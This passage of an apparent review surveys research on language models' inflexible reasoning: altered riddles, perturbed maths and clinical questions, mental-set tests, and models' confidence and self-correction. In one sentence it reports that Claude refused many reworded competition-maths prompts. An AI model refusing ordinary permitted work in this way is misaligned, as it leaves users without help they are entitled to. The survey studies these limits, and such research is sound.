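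Labels for the reasoning raise a similar difficulty. Li and colleagues developed their labelling instructions with two human annotators on a small pilot set, but the agreement figure they report (0.593, which they call moderate) is for labelling research papers in a survey of the field, not traces. Hu and colleagues did check the model that sorted their traces into pair-testing and crossing-off. Its labels matched human labels on 86 of 100 examples, a score of 0.76 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

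An error rate of 14% is tolerable if the errors are random. Suppose a model actually crosses off pairs in 10% of small problems and 90% of large ones. With 14% of each kind mislabelled, the measured rates would be about 21% and 79%, so the switch would look weaker but still be obvious. Errors that favour one group are a bigger problem. A labeller that recognises "let's consider which approach to use" more readily than a person's muttered "hang on, no" would find more strategy selection in models than in people even if there were no difference. The gap between 0.84 and 0.66 is small enough for such a bias to matter.

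## Problems that look familiar but need a different approach

Researchers can test whether a model is following a surface cue or the actual requirement by keeping a problem's form but changing one detail so that the usual strategy no longer applies. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, the question still sounds like a riddle, but there is no trick because Monday is three days after Friday.

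Luchins's extinction puzzle also looks familiar but needs a different approach. His participants picked up their habit in a few minutes of practice, whereas a language model learns its habits during training.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Bella Fascendini and colleagues at Princeton University wrote 30 pairs of this kind for *The Riddle Riddle*. The cowboy in their test arrives on Sunday and stays one night. In the original riddle of another pair, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left.

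Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each of the 60 questions ten times, giving 5,400 responses. The researchers prompted the models for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 people six questions each, three riddles and three altered versions. The researchers labelled an answer "inventive" if it relied on a trick or a non-literal reading.

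| | Models, riddles | Models, altered | People, riddles | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.9% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Inventive reasoning | 82.7% | 49.7% | 63.3% | 11.6% |

The models used inventive reasoning 33 percentage points less often when the trick was removed, while people used it 52 points less often and ended up close to zero. On the genuine riddles, the models' rate was about right. Five of the 30 have a literal answer in the researchers' own key (a sponge is full of holes and still holds water), so a perfect solver would reason inventively on about 83% of them. The models' problem was almost entirely on the altered questions, where they still reasoned inventively too often. People instead often missed the trick in the genuine riddles.

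Inventive reasoning accounted for 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered questions. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that the models were right about 91% of the time when they read an altered question literally, and about 10% of the time when they looked for a trick. (The marking accepted a few inventive answers, such as a horse called Sunday whose rider leaves on a Monday.) The models therefore seem to have failed by choosing the wrong approach rather than by carrying out the right one badly. Fascendini and colleagues didn't confirm this by telling the models to read the questions literally, but all nine models can surely take five eggs from six.

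The comparison between models and people is less well controlled than the comparison between the two kinds of question. Each person answered a mixture of riddles and plain questions in one sitting, and may have realised that some had no trick. The models received each question separately. The researchers also excluded eight human answers because the person already knew the riddle, which they could hardly do for the models.

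Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the models' responses and agreed closely with a human marker on a sample of 240. The scores above accept any answer that logically resolves the question. The researchers had registered a stricter rule in advance, which allows only one answer per question. Under that rule, people got 36.7% of the riddles right, but both groups still failed in the same directions.

### What the models remembered

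These riddles are common online, so the models may have recalled the answers instead of working them out. To test this, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. The first column below gives the share of riddles that each model completed almost verbatim. The last column is an estimate from the researchers' statistical model.

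| Model | Riddles recited | Riddles correct | Altered correct | Altered, inventive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% | 58.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% | 37.3% |
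| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% | 41.8% |

Models that recited more riddles also solved more of them (a rank correlation of 0.88). When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. That would lower a 50% chance of solving the altered version to about 43%.

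A model that can recite a riddle tends to give the familiar answer even when it no longer fits. But this evidently isn't inevitable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and hardly ever looked for a trick that wasn't there.

It is unclear why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much better. The researchers state that no model used extended reasoning, but they report switching it off only for Qwen and left the other models at their default settings. If Gemini's default includes some hidden reasoning, that could have helped. But it would not fully explain the result, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran at its default settings and looked for tricks in most of the altered questions.

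### Is following the cue a mistake?

Fascendini and colleagues consider the defence that expecting a trick in a riddle-like problem is sound statistical inference if nearly every such problem in the training data has one. They answer that, whatever this behaviour is called, the models don't evaluate the content to see whether a trick is needed.

That answer is too strong, since the models' 33-point drop in inventive reasoning shows that the content made some difference. A better answer is that, under the Bayes' rule the defence relies on, the defence works only for a solver that considers a problem's form and ignores its exact wording. If 99 in 100 riddle-like problems have a trick, the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of one. But a cowboy who leaves on Monday after three days is very unlikely to appear in a trick question. If that wording is 1,000 times as likely in a plain question, the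 odds of a trick become 99 to 1,000, or about 1 to 10, and a rational solver reads the question literally.

A better defence is that people misquote riddles. For example, if the original appears 10,000 times in the training data and one copy in 100 is garbled in a way that removes the trick, there are 100 garbled copies. If only ten people have ever asked the plain question on purpose, an altered riddle is ten times as likely to be a mistake as a real question. A model that explains about the horse may then be guessing correctly what the user wanted to ask. These numbers are invented, but probably few people have had a reason to ask how a cowboy could leave on Monday. Ideally, a model would point out that the question has no trick and also mention the famous version, but the prompt allowed only one definitive answer.

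On this view, some of the models' errors are reasonable guesses about an odd question. Errors are harder to excuse when the changed detail clearly matters in practice, such as a detail in a patient's notes.

### Does more thinking help?

The models in *The Riddle Riddle* had almost no room to reason in writing. A reasoning model could try the literal reading, confirm that it works and stop. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with reasoning switched on or with newer models, but other researchers have tried reasoning models on similar problems.

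Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made trivial versions of 97 well-known puzzles. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the three counts by −1, −1 and +2, which shifts their remainders on division by 3 by the same amount. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always differ, but if all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder. The trivial version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings every chameleon is maroon.

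Models, including reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did well on the famous puzzles but poorly on the trivial versions, often reusing steps from the harder solution. For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also wrote a trivial version in new words. In one, 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans convert each other. Every model did better on these than on the trivial versions that kept the famous wording. The logic is the same in both versions, so inability can't explain the difference, and the familiar wording must have caused it. The riddle experiment lacks this control.

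Extended reasoning can even make models worse at these problems. In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes an altered version in which the pair is "permanently infertile". A model without extended reasoning concluded that the population stays the same. A reasoning model noticed the condition but dismissed its literal meaning as trivial, decided that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. The paper treats this as a tendency to override explicit conditions. One example can't establish how common the tendency is, but it shows that a model can notice a changed condition and still fail to apply it.

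Results from prompting are more encouraging. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse than people on the altered ones. Prompts that asked for structured thinking reliably helped but didn't close the gap. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues designed the alterations to keep the structure of the reasoning but change the answer, so their test is more about recalling a stock solution than about choosing a method.

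*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) makes 13 mechanical changes to the text of competition mathematics problems without changing the mathematics. It reports that frontier models mostly handled the changes, apart from Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. An unfamiliar format therefore seems to cause the strongest models less trouble than a familiar one with the wrong associations. However, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, found that although reasoning models were clearly better than ordinary ones on simple problems, their accuracy still varied widely between versions with the same structure and difficulty.

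### Small changes that break the method

A small change to a problem can make it harder by ruling out the method that solved the original. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of American school-competition problems, and had PhD students rewrite each one in two ways. A "simple" change, often only to the numbers, leaves the original method usable. A "hard" change alters the text about as much but makes the original method fail.

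In one original problem, a random draw picks three presenters from ten people seated in a circle, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 720 ordered choices. The second presenter must sit between the other two, which gives 10 possible seats and two ways to arrange the neighbours, so the answer is 20/720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

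The simple changes serve as a control for unfamiliar wording. These are five of the 18 models:

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

Simple changes lower the models' scores little or not at all, while hard ones lower these five models' scores by between 14 and 28 points. The larger drop can't be attributed to poor choice of strategy alone, because the hard versions also need more difficult mathematics. A model could recognise that the old method fails and still be unable to carry out the new one. The same problem affects *RIDE* (2025), in which harder rewrites of mathematics problems lowered the scores of newer models, including GPT-5.

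Huang and colleagues checked how often models failed because they reused the old method. They read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version, and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. These percentages are rough because the samples are small, but they suggest that most of the failures had other causes. Huang and colleagues expect memorisation to account for a larger share of errors as models improve, because stronger models make fewer ordinary mistakes.

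The models rarely repeated a memorised answer. For most of them, fewer than 10% of errors matched the answer to the original problem. More often they reused an assumption or technique from the original, and sometimes they answered the original question instead of the new one. For example, one hard version asks for the smallest integer that satisfies an equation, where the original asked for all of them. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini found the right values but listed them all.

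Huang and colleagues didn't let the models run code, because a brute-force search trivially solves many of the problems. That makes sense for testing mathematics, but it rules out a reasonable strategy for a model with access to code. Such a model could try every seating arrangement and find the answer without detecting that the old formula no longer works.

These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and 2026 models seem to have no published scores on the hard versions. The unaltered problems have become too easy to tell the best models apart. In January 2026, Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for 500 of those problems, listed three models at 96% or above.

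### Habits in medical questions

Doctors learn that a drowsy patient on blood thinners may be bleeding into the brain and needs a scan. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a test built from habits like this. In one question, a drowsy patient takes a blood thinner but was born without a brain, so bleeding into the brain is impossible. A head scan is one of the options, but the right choice is to gather more information about the cause of the drowsiness.

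The test has 100 multiple-choice questions, each using at least one of three devices. Some questions put a familiar cue next to a fact that rules out the usual response, as with the missing brain. Some leave out something the doctor would need to know before acting. In some, a measurement near a familiar cut-off suggests treatment, but the patient's circumstances make the cut-off irrelevant. The researchers kept only questions that at least two of three physicians considered fair for a new medical graduate, so that errors would reflect inflexibility and not ignorance.

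On medical questions written by Kim and colleagues, five physicians averaged 66%, while the best of the models available in December 2024 scored between 48% and 52%. When one question made the usual blood pressure reading impossible, o1 proposed measuring it with a special forehead cuff, which doesn't exist. The models were also overconfident. When Kim and colleagues asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, models often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly.

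A year later, newer reasoning models had closed the gap with physicians. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, gave them the same questions at their highest effort setting. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast were statistically level with the physicians. Models without extended reasoning still did poorly. This is the best evidence that extended reasoning helps a model resist a habitual answer, although the reasoning models also differ from the others in age and training.

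On 20 questions, at least three of the five physicians were wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 11 of these and consistently wrong on five. Shidara and colleagues conclude that strong models may be less prone to habitual answers than people are. That is possible, but the physicians might have missed some of these questions for other reasons, such as a mistake in the answer key. Kim and colleagues had argued that flawed questions would make the models waver, and that DeepSeek-R1 had instead been firmly right or firmly wrong on most of the 20. But a wrong key wouldn't make a model waver. It would make a confident right answer look like a confident mistake. (The researchers did check the eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and most physicians had missed, and found no systematic flaw.)

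Two other factors may have inflated the newer scores. The questions have been public since the first study, so later models may have trained on them. Also, 53 of the 100 questions offer "seek more information" as an option. A model that tends to choose this option would do well wherever it is correct, even without detecting what is odd about the case.

Results are less favourable on another medical test, *MedEinst* (2026), which pairs ordinary cases with counterfactual versions that call for a different diagnosis. The paper reports that frontier models are accurate on the ordinary cases but remain "severely susceptible to statistical shortcuts" on the counterfactual ones. So models that match physicians on mARC-QA may still rely on familiar patterns elsewhere in medicine.

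### When earlier examples mislead

The habits described so far came from training, but a prompt can also create one, much as Luchins's practice puzzles did. Huang and colleagues tested this by showing each model the original problem and its solution before asking the altered version. With simple changes, nearly all the models improved, as expected when the old method still works. With hard changes, for every 100 problems that a large model had failed without the example, it now solved 24 to 40, but it also failed 18 to 40 problems that it had previously solved. Most models gained less than five points overall.

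A worked example can teach a model useful mathematics and also mislead it about which method to use. Some of the new failures are probably due to chance, and showing the model an unrelated worked example would have revealed how many.

In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) used a design closer to Luchins's. In an equation such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, a solver can cancel the sevens and add 5 and 9. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, the solver has to add everything on the left and subtract 3. The researchers gave GPT-4o and two Llama models six problems of each type, with or without the other type first. If doing the longer problems first induced a mental set, the models should have missed the shortcut in the problems that followed.

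Haq and colleagues found little sign that seeing the longer problems first gave models a mental set. It mostly raised accuracy on the shortcut problems or left it unchanged, and the number of steps in correct solutions stayed the same. They nevertheless infer a mental set because models took three steps when told to reason step by step and one step otherwise. A simpler explanation is that the models followed the instruction.

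The experiment could hardly have detected a mental set. With six problems per condition, one extra right answer raises the score by 17 percentage points. The published answer key also has three errors, such as giving 15 instead of 16 for 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6. If the researchers marked with this key, a perfect solver would have scored four out of six on the shortcut problems and five out of six on the longer ones. GPT-4o got these same scores when it reasoned step by step, whichever problems came first, so it may have solved every problem correctly and made no errors that a mental set could explain.

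*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) tested language models for this kind of fixation using puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort 16 clues into four groups of four. The show's writers plant red herrings. For example, Churchill, Marx and Castro look like a group of historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street, Chelsea and Darlinghurst, which are also gay neighbourhoods. Contestants had solved 285 of the 494 test puzzles, while GPT-4 solved at most seven. Showing GPT-4 up to ten solved puzzles made no clear difference.

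To test whether the red herrings caused GPT-4's failures, Alavi Naeini and colleagues randomly swapped groups between puzzles, which removed most of the planned overlaps. GPT-4 solved up to 68 of the resulting puzzles. It solved up to 471 in another set that had no deliberate red herrings, but those puzzles used plain dictionary categories and needed much less general knowledge. The random swap is the better test because it kept the groups the same. By that measure, the red herrings did mislead GPT-4, but it still failed on most of the puzzles after the swap.

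## Noticing that an approach is failing, and changing it

A solver that starts with the wrong method can still recover. In Luchins's puzzle with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long formula gives 42, so a solver that compares its result with the target can tell that the formula doesn't work. It must then drop the formula and find another one. A language model could miss the mismatch, detect it but carry on anyway, or start again and make the same mistake.

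The jar puzzles make failure unusually easy to notice because the question includes the target. In most problems, a model has nothing to compare its answer with and must estimate how likely it is to be right. These estimates discriminate if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and they are calibrated if, for example, answers rated at 80% are right 80% of the time. A model that rated all its right answers at 95% and all its wrong ones at 90% would discriminate perfectly, but anyone who took the numbers literally would trust its wrong answers far too much. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the probability that a random right answer gets a higher rating than a random wrong one, which is 0.5 if the model rates its answers at random.

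### Answering or delegating

Asking the model how sure it is would be the simplest way to look for such an estimate, but an unreliable one, because the model could imitate the many people in its training text who describe how sure they are. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) instead adapts a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can skip a trial they are likely to fail.

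In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model sees a series of hard questions about science or general facts. It either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, and the aim is for the pair to get as many right as possible. The prompt shows how the teammate did on earlier questions of the same kind. Ackerman also tests each model on the questions separately to find out which ones it gets right. If a model can tell what it knows, it should tend to delegate the questions it would have got wrong.

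A model could also do this by delegating whatever looks hard, without assessing itself. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, answer type, question length, the proportion of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For models whose token probabilities were available, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

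With these controls, the correlation between a model's decisions and whether it could answer the question was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. But correctness is a crude measure of confidence, since a lucky guess counts as a success. A more direct measure is how evenly the model spread its probability over the options in the separate test. The correlation between this measure and the model's decisions was nearly 0.5 for the best model, so the measure accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that model's decisions that the controls left unexplained. Newer models generally did better.

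The models had a signal, but they were not good at the game. Suppose a model and its teammate would each get half the questions right, independently of each other. The model could raise the team's score to 75% by delegating exactly the questions it would miss. In the actual games, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team beat its stronger member, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were especially inclined to answer for themselves. Several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Nearly 30% of the surface features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, as this one did.

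Ackerman's Second Chance Game is closer to a change of approach. A model is shown a question it has already answered in a separate test and told that its answer was wrong, but it isn't shown that answer. To change its answer, it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. In a comparison version, the message says only that the response was "lost in transmission". Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best made only about half the changes they should have. Ackerman checked whether random guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise to their choices could explain the models' success. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the only models whose results none of these could explain on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

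The models were also more likely to change an answer if they had initially been unsure of it. This is partly expected, because uncertain answers vary between attempts anyway. But it means the models most often repeated the answers they had been surest of, even when told in the prompt that those answers were wrong.

### Predicting success during a task

Both of Ackerman's games involve single answers, but a model writing software may take dozens of steps before it becomes clear whether its approach works. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their own success at programming, including partway through a task.

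Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at telling them apart, except within Anthropic's Claude family. The researchers then gave ten models 499 longer tasks taken from real software projects. A model could call its tools up to 70 times on each task, and rated its chance of eventual success after every call. The researchers expected the ratings to improve as the models became familiar with the task, but only four of the ten models had final ratings that separated successes from failures significantly better than their first ratings did.

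The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so at first their ratings became better at distinguishing those tasks from the ones they would fail. But their confidence also rose slowly on the tasks they were failing, and late in the work their ratings distinguished the two groups less well than at the start. Several of the Sonnet models improved again when Barkan and colleagues asked them to reflect on the finished work. A well-calibrated forecaster's average rating would stay the same throughout, because drops on the tasks going badly would offset rises on the others. A model whose confidence rises while its approach is failing has little reason to abandon it. The reasoning models were no better than the others in any of these respects.

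### What a model learns from predicting its own accuracy

Training can produce a much better signal, but the improvement may not extend far beyond the training data. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study from Anthropic, trained models to predict whether they knew an answer. It reported that they partly generalised to new tasks but struggled with calibration on them. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) offers an explanation.

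Researchers trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to choose the correct option. Without training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). With training, the correlation was 0.73 on categories of question held out from training. This training leaves the models unable to answer the questions, so the trained versions are useful only as predictors.

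A predictor could reach a high correlation in two ways. It could track accuracy, the probability the model gives to the correct option, or it could track consistency, which is how concentrated the model's probability is on any option, right or wrong. Yax and colleagues define consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01. For a model that is usually right, the two mostly go together.

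The models' predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on more distant ones. For example, the predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on other kinds of arithmetic, but consistency on science and medicine. Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency "first-person" metacognition, because the model uses information about its own state that is available for any question. They call tracking accuracy "third-person", because the model learns how well it does on particular topics, as an outside observer could. First-person metacognition transferred between datasets, while third-person metacognition appeared later in training and was limited to questions close to the training ones.

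On an unfamiliar topic, then, a model's confidence can show that it is unsure but not that it is consistently wrong. This matters for familiar-looking problems, where habits can mislead models. In Kim and colleagues' medical test, models often repeated the same wrong answer, which a signal based on consistency would rate highly. Yax and colleagues tested only factual questions and arithmetic that the models answered without written reasoning. A model that writes out its steps can also check them for errors.

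### Acting on the signal

Nelson and Narens observed that monitoring doesn't guarantee control, and current models are an example. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, had nine models rate their chance of success before solving a problem and again afterwards. Accuracy generally rose with both ratings, but the models did not consistently work longer on problems they rated low. Claude models tended to write less when they were confident, while several open models wrote more.

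Cao and colleagues used a separate program to decide whether the model should try another method. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rates the problem, solves it and rates its answer. A small classifier, fitted beforehand on 100 other problems, uses the two ratings to predict whether the answer is right. If it predicts that the answer is right, the program stops. Otherwise, the program prompts the model to try a different method and shows it the earlier answers and the reasons for doubting them, but not the earlier reasoning. If there are several attempts, the model picks the best one in a fresh context, without seeing the ratings.

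On 1,859 questions covering expert-level science, programming and problems with images, this raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%. Cao and colleagues also tried simpler ways of spending extra computation:

| Method | Attempts per question | Cost per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.0 | $0.29 | 48.3% |
| One attempt, extended with cues such as "Wait" | 1.0 | $0.67 | 51.5% |
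| Model criticises and revises its answer | 1.5 | $0.45 | 52.4% |
| Four attempts, a separate scoring model picks one | 4.0 | $1.32 | 49.8% |
| Four attempts, a language model reads them and answers | 4.0 | $1.42 | 53.7% |
| Program using the ratings | 2.4 | $0.78 | 56.9% |

Making four independent attempts and having a language model read them all gains 5.3 of the 8.6 points. The other 3.3 can't all be credited to the ratings, because the program also gives the model feedback between attempts and restricts it to choosing an existing answer at the end. The reduction in compute is easier to attribute to the ratings, because the program uses them to stop early on highly rated answers. It does better than making four attempts at every question, with little more than half the compute.

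A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the ratings more directly, but it is too small to be conclusive. On 100 questions, a single attempt got 44.0% right, retrying at random with the same average number of attempts as the full program got 45.7%, and the full program got 47.0%. These are differences of one to three questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the full program runs from 37% to 57%. The extra attempts probably account for more than half of the improvement, but the exact share is uncertain.

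The ratings after solving also varied much more between problems (standard deviation 0.270) than between attempts at the same problem (typically 0.048). In the 100-question experiment, at least one of four attempts was right on 53% of the questions, but the highest-rated attempt was right on only 44%, the same as making a single attempt. So the ratings can help decide whether to try again, which is effort allocation, but they are little help in deciding which of two methods to keep.

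The reliability of confidence ratings also varies between models. Of the nine models Cao and colleagues tested, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave ratings that passed all their tests of discrimination and calibration. Most of the others ranked their answers reasonably well but gave percentages far from their actual accuracy. The ratings Gemma 4 gave before solving barely distinguished the problems it would get right from those it would get wrong. For most models, then, an answer rated 90% is more likely to be right than one rated 70%, but its chance of being right may not be close to 90%.

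### Recovering from a poor start

Cao and colleagues' program hides the earlier reasoning from the model because a model that sees it may repeat the mistakes in it. When they showed it in the 100-question experiment, accuracy fell to 40%, which was lower than with a single attempt, but only by four questions.

Luo and colleagues (2025) examined this danger within a single solution in *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*. They took competition problems that a reasoning model solved only some of the time and had the same model continue from the first 15% of a failed solution. Each model continued each of ten such openings 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the models started from scratch, an effect Luo and colleagues call the "prefix dominance trap".

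A 20-point drop is too small to support Oh and Gobet's description of models in this trap as seldom recovering. A model that solves 60% of the problems from scratch would still solve 40% from the poor openings, two-thirds of its usual rate. The sample is also small, at ten problems per model. Nor does the result show what was wrong with the openings, which might have contained a poor choice of method, a misread condition or a slip in arithmetic. Oh and Gobet's explanation, that models begin writing without first assessing the task and selecting a strategy, is plausible, but they present no experiment that tests it.

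Models recover better if they can see other attempts. Luo and colleagues ran several attempts in parallel and had each one periodically send the others a short summary of its approach and results. For a model with 14 billion parameters, this reduced the loss from 19.9 points to 7.8. The models could evidently use a better approach when another attempt supplied it, but a summary can also contain a correct result, which the model may only have to copy. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes an alternative that needs no other attempts. It trains the model on the openings of failed solutions so that the model learns to recover from them.

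### A second attempt with the same mistake

A model that continues from a bad opening has to detect the problem itself. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) removed this difficulty by telling models which of their answers had failed. If detecting the problem were the only obstacle, the second attempts should have been much better.

Eight models each had to produce sets of four trick questions. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. A classic example asks for the price of a ball when a bat and the ball together come to $1.10 and the bat is $1.00 dearer. The right answer is 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20. The models were not allowed to reuse questions from published versions of the test. In half the sessions they had to invent the questions, and in the other half they had to find suitable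 existing ones.

Only 23% of the questions in the models' first attempts followed the rules. The models then explained why the other questions had failed, wrote advice for themselves and tried again, which brought the total to 44%. When a second attempt also failed, it failed in the same way 85.4% of the time. Most failures were of a few common kinds, so many of these repeats would have occurred by chance. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate the chance rate at 74.7%, about 11 percentage points below the rate they observed.

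Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mostly from trying again. The overall figures fit this, because the models replaced about 27% of the failed questions with valid ones, not much more than their 23% success rate at the first attempt. But the success rate fell from about 17% at the first attempt to 13% at the second when the models had to invent questions, and rose from 29% to 44% when they had to find existing ones. Something more than luck seems to have helped them find valid questions at the second attempt. It may not have been the reflection, since simply asking for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three styles of written advice.

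A model's written reflection can have little effect on what it does next. In one failure, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that spread exponentially and wrongly stated that the riddle did not appear in the published tests. After reflecting on the failure, it chose the same riddle again and gave the same justification.

Other language models marked the questions, and their marks agreed only moderately with those of human markers (0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The task also gives a model nothing to recompute, and Li and colleagues found that models check their steps much less on such problems.

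### Sorting cards by a changing rule

Models can change their approach very well when feedback is immediate and there are few alternatives. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s. The solver matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. It isn't told which rule applies, only whether each match was right. After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without notice. A solver that keeps sorting by colour after the rule has changed to shape shows a mental set.

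A group of 30 healthy adults completed an average of 4.7 runs of ten correct answers within 64 cards. The models completed between 4.6 and 5.0 when they read descriptions of the cards and reasoned step by step. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 6.3 errors from sticking to an old rule, compared with 6.9 for people. Because the rule changes without warning, at least one such error after each change is hard to avoid, so neither could have made many fewer.

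When the models had to answer immediately, they averaged less than one run. They usually failed to find the first rule, so this result doesn't show that they were unable to give one up. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped mainly by letting them check each possible rule against the feedback on earlier cards.

Hao and colleagues also wrote a version of the test about planetary systems, in which orbits, atmospheres and moons replace shape, colour and number. The results followed the same pattern, so the models were not relying on the familiar wording. They might still have recognised the structure of a well-known test.

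The card test gives external feedback after every move and has only three rules to consider. In programming tasks like Barkan and colleagues', an agent repairing software may get no clear feedback until it has finished, and it has no list of alternative approaches to choose from.

### Problems that no method solves

Changing methods helps only if some method works. With jars of 12, 18 and 6 units, a solver can measure only multiples of 6, so it cannot measure exactly 20 units. If a second puzzle leaves out the size of one jar, there may be a solution, but the solver lacks the information to find it. A third puzzle might have a solution that the solver isn't capable of finding. Repeated attempts will fail in all three cases, but the solver should respond differently to each, by explaining why the first puzzle is impossible, asking for the missing size in the second, and passing the third to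 someone else.

Whether to attempt a doubtful problem depends on the cost of being wrong. If a right answer gains G, a wrong one loses L and declining scores zero, a solver should answer when its probability p of being right satisfies

p > L / (G + L)

The threshold is 50% when the gain from a right answer (G) equals the loss from a mistake (L), and 75% when L is three times G. When L is zero, guessing is always worthwhile. Yax and colleagues note that ordinary training and testing reward a model for always producing an answer, which encourages it to make something up when it lacks the information.

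Barkan and colleagues tested this decision by offering a model a series of nine contracts, each for a programming task. The model could accept or decline each contract. If it accepted, it earned $1 for succeeding and lost $1 for failing. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, which makes the expected profit zero for a model that accepts everything. The prompt listed the earlier contracts and their outcomes, so the model could learn from its failures.

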